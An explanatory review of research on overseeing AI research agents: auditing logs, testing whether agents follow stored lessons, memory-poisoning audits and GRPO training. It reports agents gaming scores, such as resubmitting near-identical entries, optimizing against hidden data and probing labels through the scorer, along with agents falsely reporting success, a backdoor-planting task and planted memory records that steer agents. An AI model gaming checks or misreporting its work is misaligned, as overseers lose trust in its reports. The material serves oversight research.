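| Trace path | Runs 1–10 and 21–30, the card, the saved copy of the library that the agent loaded, the plan | One comment in the plan |
| Later change | An earlier draft of the plan alternated the two kinds of trial; the final plan puts filtering first | The idea is gone from the plan |
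| What the overseer can do | Open the runs, check the counts, ask whether the new data resembles the old | Ask the agent, or pay for a trial |

Models tend to propose filtering even without the lesson, so if the agent hadn't written a draft before loading the card, the overseer would see that the plan agrees with the lesson but not whether the lesson changed it.

A choice that can't be traced to an experiment may still be a good one. Decisions not to try something are especially hard to trace, because they produce no run that an overseer could inspect later. A list of dead ends like the one Épi keeps would preserve the agent's reason for such a decision, but storing the reason doesn't make it easier to check if it isn't based on an experiment.

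### More records than readers

An overseer can trace a chosen direction back to a recorded experiment only if someone checks the logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that tracking software logs whatever developers set it to log. If the agent's account of a run differs from the logged settings, nobody finds out until an auditor compares the two.

Auditors judge AI research much more accurately when they have the workflow files. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites work by Luo and colleagues on hidden methodological failures in research by two AI systems. Audits that used only the finished manuscript were right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would give 50%. With the workflow files, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

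Overseers can miss errors even when the record is complete. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted errors in the claims of several research agents and asked AI auditors to find them and cite evidence from the trace. Auditors did better on DiscoveryAgent's own traces, which have checkpoints and provenance links, than on those of two other systems. Even auditors running GPT-5.6 Sol missed errors when the relevant evidence was hard to locate. In one case, all three auditors overlooked that a report had dropped a warning that the agent had used the same data to select and evaluate a model.

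People face the same problem with less time. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents daily or almost daily. All of them had trouble recovering what an agent had decided and why. One, whose runs last 5 to 30 minutes, spends 30 minutes to an hour making sense of each. Two others, whose runs can last 19 hours or more, reported spending "2+" hours. These answers are rough, but they suggest that people examine a smaller share of a longer run, which also contains more decisions.

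Suh and colleagues built a tool that draws a run as a tree of directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with its reasons. Fourteen researchers reviewed one long run with the tool and another with an ordinary chat window and file list. They reported that the tool made the agent's decisions clearer and reviewing much less work, but their ratings may not match how well they understood the run.

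### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

*automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes their attempts to read agents' experiment records. In each run, four to six Claude agents work on one task for about 16 hours. They submit each finding as a pull request (a packaged change to shared code, here with a hypothesis and a result). Software scores it on hidden data and posts the score to a leaderboard. A run produces about 200 pull requests, which would take one person about 33 hours to read at ten minutes each, about twice as long as the run.

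The team's best tool is the "check-in". They copy an agent's conversation partway through the run and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without the competition. A second model rates from 0 to 100 how well the stated goal and the actual behaviour match what the researcher wanted.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that the run had gone smoothly, and the scores rose steadily. But the check-ins revealed that one agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor and another had begun optimizing directly against the hidden score. A third had submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping one would score well by chance, and admitted this when asked.

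In the second run, the agents had to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that survives later training of the model. Their entries reached the maximum score almost at once, so the agents invented harder tests and found a method that held up against them. This was the most successful of the three runs, but it was hard to follow because the agents' language drifted into private shorthand. In one late title, an experiment "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

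In the third run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that the AI-safety community has absorbed Claude's opinions, and language models judged the drafts. The agents almost immediately worked out that the judges' scores were noisy and began resubmitting the same text. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked the agents to try new things, changed the scoring and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The researchers acknowledge that fixing the post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged this.

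Human readers judged one run too favorably and another too harshly. The researcher in the first run missed the gaming. When the team repeated the blog-post task, the researcher dismissed the whole run, but the check-ins then showed stretches of real work. One agent, restarted with a fresh context, stopped resubmitting and began collecting posts from a research forum, until it lost first place and went back to chasing the score. The team suspects that a researcher who already has an idea of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

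The repeats also suggest that a run's log may not reveal where an idea came from. The two blog-post runs used different models and settings, and the researchers intervened in only one. Yet agents in both found a Claude model hard-coded in a test suite in Inspect, an evaluation framework. Both groups then calculated what share of Inspect's code changes Claude had written and used that as their main evidence. An overseer reading either log would find a believable series of steps leading to the idea. But because the two groups reached it independently, it probably owed more to the task and to what Claude models have in common than to anything that happened in one run.

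Three runs by one team can't show how common any of this is. A check-in is also a self-report, as the team stresses, and the question about competition is a leading one. Chen and colleagues found less gaming across a larger sample. Their agents proposed 1,601 methods. One model scanned every transcript and a second reviewed the suspicious ones, confirming cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same training in the hope of a better score. At half an hour per transcript, reading all of them would have taken a person about 800 hours, so the team relied on models for most of the reading.

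### Can summaries stand in for reading?

If nobody can read the full record, an agent could summarize it. Researchers tested how much a summary can convey, using 48 invented languages with grammar rules taken from real ones in place of research. A strong model received 100 example translations in each language, worked out the grammar, and wrote a summary within a fixed length. A weaker model then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases, or to judge whether a given translation was correct. All the models had the vocabulary, so the summary only had to convey the grammar.

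Skill at the task did not guarantee a useful summary. Given the 100 examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of the new phrases correctly, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 99%. With a 150-token summary by Opus, the weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, reached 43%, about the same as with all 100 examples (40%). Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples did.

In one of the published summaries, Sonnet wrote that the language's word for "not" depends on whether the subject is a living creature, when it actually depends on the last letter of the verb. Sonnet also got the word order wrong. Both rules are specific and easy to understand, and a reader with only the summary would have no reason to doubt them. An overseer who reads a clear lesson without seeing the runs behind it is in much the same position.

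The models also differed when the researchers scrambled the word order of some examples, which made the evidence conflict. Opus often declined to state a rule, but Sonnet kept stating one even when half the examples were scrambled.

The results are more encouraging for checking translations than for producing them, and an overseer's job is closer to checking. With summaries, Gemma judged up to 77% of translations correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and did better than with all 100 examples. No summary helped Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker model, to translate, but with summaries it judged 64% of translations correctly, against 51% with the vocabulary alone. Gemma translated best, at 50%, when it had both the summary and the examples. That favours keeping each lesson next to its runs, so that an overseer can use the summary to interpret the log.

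Even with the best summary, Gemma performed far worse than the model that wrote it. The setting is also easier than research, because every language had a fixed grammar that the researchers could check the summaries against. They assumed an honest summarizer, and they note that a summary may leave out rare findings, which in safety research could be the important ones.

### Results that people can still follow

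Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, published in April 2026, shows how well agents can do when a problem has a clear score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label its training data. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

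PGR = (s − w) / (g − w)

Here *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *g* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and 1 means it did as well as it does when trained on correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. The agents could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, so the test data served partly as tuning data. Some also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted, such as changing one answer at a time to learn the true labels from the score. Anthropic disqualified those entries.

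On new data, which gives a fairer test, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The next best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's training system, the gain was within the noise.

The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to common storage, with the important logs kept outside the agents' reach. An agent's next idea could therefore come from another agent's experiment, so an overseer has to be able to trace ideas across agents. The researchers tried three ways of sharing findings: a keyword search, a search service agents could query, and a full copy of the findings in each agent's workspace. The copies worked best because agents came across useful results they would not have known to search for. But copies may make tracing harder. A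 query leaves a record of what the agent was looking for, whereas an agent browsing a folder may open dozens of findings, and the overseer has to guess which one mattered.

Agents made much more progress when each started from a different assigned direction, even one as vague as "reweight the data". Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the strong model train on its own predictions, though they still reached almost three times the human score. An assigned direction is also the easiest kind to trace, since it is in the prompt.

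In Chen and colleagues' later study, giving each of five agents a different human idea did not help. Wider exploration was not associated with higher scores in that study either, so it is unclear why its result differed from the April one.

In development runs, Wen and colleagues found that tighter control reduced performance. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence (propose, plan, write code, test, train, analyse) did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow, which designed small experiments to test an idea before committing to it. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance also led to much worse results. Wen and colleagues did not test these findings at full scale. If they hold, they are awkward for overseers, because fixed stages would leave a plan and a result in predictable places.

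For now, people can follow the methods the agents come up with. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying these methods took them far less time than proposing such methods themselves would have. They call one method, Overlap Density, "alien", but a person can understand each step from a page of pseudocode. The method scores each training example by how well the weak model's label fits the strong model's internal representation of the data, for instance by checking whether similar examples have the same label, then trains on the highest-scoring half. To learn why the agent tried the method, an overseer also needs the log. The agents' logs include failed attempts, which human researchers seldom publish.

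Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a companion post, warns that models' ideas could become much harder to verify over time, and says people will need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Wen and colleagues expect such ideas to emerge eventually if developers optimize agents only for outcomes. They suggest "legibility training", which would reward agents for work that people can understand, but they have not tried it.

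## Do written lessons actually drive the agent's choices?

A trace can't show whether an agent would have made the same choice without the lesson it cites. To find that out, an overseer has to change the lesson and have the agent choose again.

### Changing the lesson and rerunning the choice

In the 40-trial example, the agent planned a new project on uncleaned web text, put five filtering trials first and cited its insight card. To test whether the card influenced the plan, the overseer restores the files as they stood just before planning, edits only the card, and has the agent plan again. The same model can write different plans from the same files, so the overseer collects 50 plans for each version of the card and counts how many start with filtering. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible outcomes.

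| Version of the card | Agent that uses the card | Agent that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Deleted | 41 | 41 |
| Corrupted (key words scrambled) | 42 | 41 |
| Shuffled (swapped for a card from an unrelated project) | 40 | 42 |
| Replaced with its opposite (architecture changes helped in 9 of 10 trials, filtering in 2 of 10) | 9 | 43 |

Deleting, corrupting or shuffling the card hardly changes the plans in either case, because the model tends to choose filtering anyway. If the card made no difference, a gap at least as large as 46 against 41 would still appear in about 23% of such comparisons (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The two agents can be told apart only by giving them the opposite card.

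The opposite card has to be believable. The original lists run numbers, and an agent that opens those runs will see that the new counts don't match and may rightly disregard the card. The overseer would then wrongly conclude that the agent ignores its lessons. The overseer therefore has to alter the log entries to match or block access to them during the test. Obvious damage to the text causes a similar problem. *HiMPO* (2026), a method for training agents to manage their memory, avoids explicit corruption markers in its tests because a trained agent may recognise them and refuse to use the passage.

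A change in behaviour is not enough either, since an unrelated card might just distract the agent. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) makes this point about robots whose actions depend on what happened earlier in a task. Replacing a robot's memory with one from an episode with the opposite target sent the robot towards that target, which was wrong for the current task. The robot was following the memory's content, not just reacting to the edit. In the same way, the opposite card should shift the agent's plans towards architecture changes.

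### Agents follow raw records more than lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran tests of this kind on four systems that learn from stored experience without changing the model's weights. The systems were ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, which gives a team of agents a shared memory. The tests covered 13 language models and nine benchmarks.

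The researchers distinguish two kinds of experience. Raw experience is a step-by-step record of an earlier attempt, similar to an experiment log. Condensed experience is the advice a model writes from such records, similar to a lesson. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or swapped in records from unrelated tasks. They emptied the advice, corrupted it, or replaced it with strings of symbols or irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion". Then they measured how often the agents succeeded.

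Changing the agents' raw records usually lowered their performance, but changing the written advice usually did not. On simulated household tasks, a G-Memory team running Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time. Its success rate fell to 47.8% when its reference records came from unrelated tasks, but only to 77.6% when symbols replaced the advice. A team running GPT-5.2 fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps in the records of its own earlier work. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using ExpeL on questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, scored 53 with the original advice and between 47 and 56 with altered versions. The pattern held across six Qwen3 models of increasing size, so using a larger model did not fix it.

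The raw records might have distracted the agent from the advice, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which stores only advice. Removing the advice lowered success on all four kinds of website they tried, but corrupting it, making it irrelevant or replacing it with symbols made little difference. Having some text in that part of the prompt helped the agent, but what the text said hardly mattered.

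They propose three causes:

- **The advice is often vague or wrong for the task.** They examined web tasks that an agent solved without the advice and failed with it. For Qwen3-14B, between 61% and 87% of these failures, depending on the website, came from advice that drew the agent away from the user's request. Others came from outdated assumptions about a page, or from jumping to a conclusion.
- **Models give more weight to what is in front of them.** The researchers estimated how strongly each part of the prompt affected the output of Qwen3 models. The advice had little influence throughout, and the agent's current attempt dominated in the later layers. They measured this only at the last step, so advice that shaped the early steps would show up as influence from those steps.
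- **The model may already know enough.** On 100 questions from each of two benchmarks that need several facts, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL answered 62% and 48% correctly. With altered advice it answered 63–65% and 44–47%. With 100 questions, differences this small could easily be chance.

The third cause applies directly to the filtering example, where the model's training already favours the recommendation on the card.

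Success rates can also hide a lesson's influence. If a lesson turns ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures, the success rate stays the same. In one web task, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. The stored lesson was not to open an order's details if the total was visible, so the agent wrongly answered $2,126.32 from the list. Without the lesson, it opened the order and found the right figure, $365.42. An overseer who wants to know why an agent made a choice should therefore compare its choices with and without the lesson, as well as its scores.

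The corruption test is also weaker than it sounds. In the published example, the researchers inserted tags containing the word "corrupted" into two search tips and removed a few words. Most of the advice remained readable, so an agent that still followed it would have lost little.

The benchmarks consist of factual questions, exam problems, maths puzzles, simulated household chores and errands on websites, and none of them is a research task. Much of the advice is as general as "refine the search query", whereas a good research lesson specifies the data, the comparison and the counts. Zhao and colleagues recommend giving the agent more specific advice at the point when it needs it.

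Other experiments suggest that agents do use written notes when they need them. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested agents trained with reinforcement learning to save notes in files. It split each run, just after the agent lost its earlier context, into copies that differed only in the notes. Blanking the notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 points on average, and swapping in notes from another task lowered it by 11.5. These notes described the agent's own unfinished task, so the agent had more reason to rely on them than on general advice.

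In a follow-up, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents performed better when they could ask for past experience while reasoning than when they received it once at the start or at every step. Removing the experience at the points where agents had asked for it consistently lowered performance. The requests also give overseers a record of when the agent consulted its lessons, though not of whether it followed them.

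### Experience carried from one research task to the next

The closest evidence on research comes from Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. The nine problem families included classifying synthetic data, finding the formula behind a set of measurements, forecasting electricity use and traffic, and making predictions from real-world tables. They gave well-known datasets neutral names so that agents couldn't recognise them and apply a familiar solution.

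In the persistent condition, an agent kept its session, code and results from one problem to the next. In the reset condition, it started each problem with a fresh session and an empty workspace. Agents could submit several solutions, but the researchers scored them on hidden data only after the run. They compared the first solutions, the final solutions and the search in between. For the search, they used

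U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ max { rⱼ : tⱼ ≤ t } dt

where *B* is the time budget and *rⱼ* is the hidden score of the solution that the agent submitted at time *tⱼ*. This is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the whole half hour, and it counts as zero until the first valid submission. An agent can therefore do well by finding a good solution early.

The table gives the persistent score minus the reset score, in points on a 100-point scale, averaged over the nine families. It leaves out the first problem in each sequence, where there was nothing to carry over.

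| Agent | First solution | Search | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |

All five agents searched more efficiently with persistence, but only Sonnet 4.6 clearly improved its final score. Most of that gain came from two task families, formula-finding (+41.2) and energy forecasting (+18.5). Its gain across the other seven averaged about 1.2 points.

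The advantage came mainly from a faster start. Kimi K3 took 9.5 minutes to submit its first valid solution with persistence and 18.7 without. Averaged over the five agents, the lead in best score fell from 24.0 points after a quarter of the time to 1.2 at the deadline. When Qin and colleagues started each run's clock at its first valid submission, Sonnet kept a search gain of 6.6 points, but the other agents' gains were between −1.1 and +1.5. When they also subtracted the quality of the first solution, no agent kept an advantage. There is little sign that experience improved the agents' research after the first solution.

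Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs each. The researchers repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its search gain varied by up to 7.14 points. They call this variation small, but it is larger than that agent's average search gain. The search results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 are therefore uncertain.

### Relevant cards, shuffled cards and no cards

A persistent session carries over code and habits as well as lessons. To isolate the lessons, Qin and colleagues ran four of the agents on the energy-forecasting sequence with a fresh session for every problem. Only insight cards, with the same six fields as the card in the 40-trial example, passed from one problem to the next. The agents received cards from earlier problems in the sequence in one condition, cards from unrelated sequences in another, and no cards in a third.

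The next table compares relevant cards with shuffled ones in the first three columns of results, and with no cards in the last.

| Agent | First solution | Search | Final solution | Final solution, against no cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +5.9 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +3.9 | −27.3 | −3.2 | +0.3 |
| Opus 5 | +2.6 | −15.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −2.9 | +25.6 | −0.2 | +14.7 |

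Relevant cards gave three of the four agents better first solutions than shuffled cards did, but barely changed the final results. Each figure is an average over only four problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's median gain on first solutions is only 0.2, so one or two problems probably account for most of its average gain.

For the same three agents, relevant cards lowered the search score. A quarter of the way through, Opus 5 scored 51.8 points lower with relevant cards than with shuffled ones. This pattern would appear if the agents found a better first solution but took longer to find it, because the score stays at zero until they have a valid solution.

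Relevant and shuffled cards raised final scores by about the same amount. Compared with having no cards, Sonnet gained 14.7 points with relevant cards and 14.9 with shuffled ones, while GPT-5.4 gained 5.0 and 4.8. Some of the shuffled cards came from other forecasting problems and may have contained general advice that the agents used. The experiment had no condition that kept the layout of the cards and removed their content, so it can't show whether the advice helped or the agents just worked differently with any cards in front of them.

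A final score also depends on what an agent does after using a lesson. In one persistent run, GPT-5.6 Sol reused its earlier forecasting method, refitted it to the new data and reached an error of 0.545 on the hidden data within five minutes. It then kept tuning against the data it could see and submitted a model with an error of 1.049. The reset run finished at 0.523. Comparing only the final scores would miss that experience had helped the agent find a competitive model quickly.

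### Lessons that hold an agent back

The agents' transcripts show how the same kind of card can help or hurt. Qin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each outcome is.

On a solar-power problem, an agent running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, received cards that recommended a seasonal model with a correction for the remaining errors. The agent wrote that it would not assume the approach transferred without checking. It found that the strongest repeating pattern was about 288 steps long, not the 96 it had inherited, and changed the model to match. Its first solution had an error of 0.545, compared with 1.406 with shuffled cards. By the end, the errors were 0.413 and 0.477.

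Sonnet 4.6 was less careful on an electricity-transformer problem. It had 21 cards from earlier problems, some describing data with almost the same layout. It wrote that these described "this exact dataset" and adopted the type of correction model they listed as the best known result. It had a valid solution after 9.2 minutes, with an error of 0.588. With 21 unrelated cards it took 21.4 minutes, but explored more widely, chose a different type of model and reached an error of 0.543. With no cards it reached 0.538. The detailed cards apparently made Sonnet confident enough to stop exploring. A scope field can prevent this only if the agent checks it against the new data.

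Opus 5 drew a sensible lesson and then applied it too strictly. In a persistent run, it began by training a large set of models and ran out of time before saving any solution. It then wrote a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes, before any tuning. On the next problem, it trained a small model on part of the data, made two valid submissions and scored 0.978. The reset agent combined 11 neural networks and scored 0.998. Other work on the same computer slowed some runs, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

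Experience can also make an agent stop checking. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes agents that used a tool successfully, then used it again after it had changed without notice. They failed but reported success. With incomplete documentation, they did worse than agents with no experience. Checking the stored result reliably caught the problem but required extra model calls. Version labels and pointers to the documentation did not reliably catch it. These agents did rely on what they had learned, so an overseer who establishes that a lesson is faithful still has to check whether it is true.

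### What an unused lesson does to an audit

A lesson that the agent ignores misleads an auditor because it gives a good reason for a choice that has another cause. In the filtering example, the auditor can open the 20 runs, confirm the counts and approve the plan on that evidence. But if the agent would have started with filtering regardless of the card, that evidence had no bearing on the decision. The auditor may also expect the agent to obey the card's failure conditions, but an agent that ignores the card won't necessarily do so, and editing the card won't change its plans. Without a card, the auditor would at least know to look elsewhere for the agent's reason.

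Better scores don't show that an agent is acting on the content of its written lessons. The ReasoningBank agents did better with advice than without it, but did about as well when a string of symbols replaced the advice. Extra text might, for example, prompt an agent to work more carefully regardless of its content. A developer who sees scores rise after adding a lesson library has good reason to keep it, but can't yet cite the lessons as the agent's reasons.

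Auditors can look for ignored lessons with less effort by reading the transcript. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool for coding agents in which a separate branch of the agent reviews the exchange and gives each stored item one of four verdicts: the agent violated it, it shaped what the agent did, it did not apply, or it had no visible effect. In one example, a stored rule required amounts in whole cents, and the review found that the agent had entered 12.5. After the user made the rule mandatory, the agent entered 1250. This kind of review is good at finding violations but less reliable when it concludes that a lesson shaped a choice, because the agent might have made the same choice without the lesson.

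When judgment is written down, an overseer can run the causal test without retraining the model. Testing the five versions of the filtering card takes 250 plans, and the agent doesn't have to run any of the planned trials. The overseer can also test the card before the agent acts on it. If the judgment were in the weights, the equivalent test would require retraining the model with the 40 trials removed or reversed.

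### Finding the lesson behind an action

Sometimes the overseer starts from a bad action and doesn't know which lesson to test. Deleting each lesson in turn from a library of 200 and collecting 50 plans each time would take 10,000 plans. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search to the entries the agent retrieved for that action.

In this attack, a malicious user plants false records in an agent's memory through ordinary conversation, and the records later steer the agent's answers to other people. In one test, the records shifted the letters of multiple-choice answers whenever a question contained the word "food". In the other, they led a shopping agent to buy a particular brand whenever a customer asked for a toothbrush.

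MemAudit removes one retrieved entry at a time, reruns the agent and records how much the harm decreases:

influence(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y₋ₘ)

Here *q* is the request, *y* is the agent's original output, *y₋ₘ* is its output without entry *m*, and *h* is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. An entry's influence score is 1 if removing it prevents the harm. MemAudit also gives each entry an anomaly score, which is high when the entry contradicts others on similar subjects. It combines the two scores, with 60% of the weight on influence, and deletes the highest-ranking entries.

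With GPT-4o, the attack on the question-answering agent succeeded 70% of the time. Deleting entries by influence alone reduced this to 32%, by anomaly alone to 46%, and by both to 0%. On the shopping agent, using both reduced the success rate from 83.3% to 0%. The 0% results are sensitive to the weighting. On the question-answering test, the attack succeeded 34% of the time when influence had 40% of the weight instead, and 29% when it had 80%. Tan and colleagues report these comparisons on the same tests as the main result. For DeepSeek, they also report success rates of both 10% and 0% after the audit for what appears to be the same setting.

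The MemAudit paper acknowledges that the method can delete useful entries but doesn't measure how often it does. Its success rate covers only the requests under attack, so it wouldn't reveal whether the agent had become worse at other requests. False positives could be a serious problem for research lessons. If most of the cards in a library say that filtering helps, a correct new card saying that it doesn't help on encyclopedia text will contradict its neighbours and get a high anomaly score, just as a planted card might.

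The influence score can also wrongly attribute a change in the agent's output to the deleted entry. The output may change by chance between two runs. It may also change because the software searches the memory again after the deletion and retrieves another entry instead. Repeating each rerun would help with chance changes, but not with those caused by the replacement entry.

The opposite error, missing an entry's influence, occurs when several entries support the same action. With poisoned records making up 25% of the memory, the attack on the GPT-4o question-answering agent still succeeded 60% of the time after the audit, and at 50% it succeeded 90% of the time. Removing one record had little effect because others still supported the same action, and the false records no longer stood out. Honest mistakes can accumulate in the same way. If an agent writes three cards that all overstate the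 case for filtering, deleting any one of them may leave the plan unchanged, so each will seem to have had no influence. The overseer would have to delete all three together. When the errors are too widespread for that, Tan and colleagues suggest measures such as rolling back the memory.

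## What happens when experience is trained into the weights?

Once developers train a model on the agent's experience, an overseer has no text to edit. Training changes the model's behavior by adjusting millions or billions of parameters.

### Four routes from experience to weights

The most direct way to train experience into the weights is reinforcement learning on outcomes, which makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely. The developer needs a way to score results but doesn't have to describe what a good choice looks like.

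Developers can also keep only the successful attempts and fine-tune the model on them, so that it learns to reproduce its own text as it once learned to reproduce human text. In the 40-trial example, this would keep 12 filtering trials and 4 architecture trials and drop the 24 failures. Dropping failures can mislead the model. Suppose the agent ran 30 filtering trials with 12 successes and 5 architecture trials with 4 successes. The training data would still contain three filtering trials for every architecture trial, so training would weaken the model's original six-to-one preference for filtering but not reverse it, even though architecture changes succeeded at twice the rate.

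A developer can also start from written lessons and train the model to behave without the notes as it did with them in its context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, describes a system called PEAM that turns retrieved memories into skills. PEAM stores these skills in adapters (small sets of extra parameters), with separate adapters for each category of task. The notes remain readable if the developer keeps them, but training can pass on only the influence they had. If an agent ignores its written advice, as the agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests mostly did, the trained model will learn little from that advice.

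The fastest route updates an adapter while the agent is still working. TMEM, another system in the survey, writes what the agent learns during an episode into such an adapter, so the model doesn't have to reread a long history at every step. The agent may therefore act on something it has just learned before anyone has checked what changed. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another survey, points out that developers normally keep an adapter fixed after training, so it serves as a working memory only if they also specify how to write to it, use it and roll it back.

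### One training step with four rollouts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in a paper on mathematical reasoning, is a common way to do reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model makes several attempts at one task, and training compares them with one another. In an invented example, an agent makes four attempts to improve a small language model on uncleaned web text, and a grader scores each from 0 to 1.

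| Rollout | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filtered the data, then halved the learning rate | 0.9 | +1.57 |
| 2 | Changed the architecture | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Filtered the data more strictly | 0.4 | −0.39 |
| 4 | Changed the architecture, and the first run crashed | 0.2 | −1.18 |

The last column shows how far each reward lies from the group's average, in standard deviations:

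Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here *G* is the number of rollouts, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.255. *OR Else* (2026) explains that a rollout scoring above the group's mean gets a positive advantage, and one scoring below it gets a negative advantage. Rollout 2 scores exactly the mean, so it has no effect on the model.

Training then adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, in the form that *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives:

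J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

The inner sum runs over the |oᵢ| tokens of rollout *i*. The ratio ρ is the probability the model now gives to a token divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the rollout, so it starts at 1. Increasing *J* makes the tokens of rollout 1 more probable and those of rollouts 3 and 4 less probable. The clip function removes the incentive to move any ratio further than ε from 1, which limits how much one group of rollouts can change the model.

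*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that every token in a completion gets the same value. The +1.57 therefore applies to the sentence in which the agent decided to filter, the line that halved the learning rate, and any pointless step, such as opening the same file twice. Training makes the whole sequence more probable.

When rollouts share a choice, their effects on it add up. If the four rollouts are equally long, starting with filtering gets 1.57 − 0.39 = +1.18, and starting with the architecture gets 0 − 1.18 = −1.18. The model becomes more likely to start with filtering on tasks like this one.

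The lower learning rate might explain the whole gain. A person reading the four transcripts could suspect this because rollout 3 also filtered the data and scored only 0.4. GRPO has no step for checking such explanations. It doesn't record that filtering helped, how often it did, or under what conditions, such as "on uncleaned text". Over thousands of rollouts, many coincidences cancel out because some runs lower the learning rate without filtering and others filter without lowering it. The model can therefore end up with a sound preference, but it won't have recorded a reason for it.

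Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem. If the four rewards had been 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the advantages would have been +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of 0.01, which could easily be noise in the grading, would affect the model almost as much as the gap between 0.9 and 0.5 did. The textbook describes this bias for questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

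### Faraday learns to replicate papers

A developer who wants to train research judgment has to decide what to reward. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) chose replication in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. Their laboratory, Inherent, took 100 well-known papers, removed individual results figures, and turned each missing figure into a task. The resulting set, Replica, has 242 training tasks from machine learning and 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. The agent gets the rest of the paper, the figure's caption, one hour, and one-seventh of a GPU, and has to run real experiments that reproduce the figure. Many of the original experiments are too large for these limits, so the agent has to decide what to shrink and what to keep.

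The agent, Faraday, is a version of the open-weights model Qwen3.6-27B. Its instructions forbid it to write code, so it has to delegate coding to Codex, a tool that runs a much larger model. Training therefore mostly improves its judgment about what to investigate, how to fit experiments to the budget and whether a replication has worked.

Another language model supplies the reward. Before training, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a grading guide for each task without seeing the missing figure. After each rollout, a judge running GPT-5.5 has up to ten minutes to examine the agent's files, its full transcript and the original figure, and can rerun the code. The reward is the average of the judge's scores, each from 0 to 1, for the figure's likeness to the original, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing budget, and integrity.

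In the last part of training, the judge also distributed credit among the agent's turns (a turn is one message and the tool calls in it). Each turn *k*, with *nₖ* tokens, gets a credit weight *uₖ*, scaled so that

Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

Suppose rollout 1 above has a 200-token planning turn and 800 tokens of routine work, and the judge weights them 3 to 1. Scaling turns the weights into 2.14 and 0.71. Each planning token then gets an advantage of 3.36 and each routine token gets 1.12, instead of 1.57 for both. In a rollout with a negative advantage, the same weighting makes training discourage the planning tokens most.

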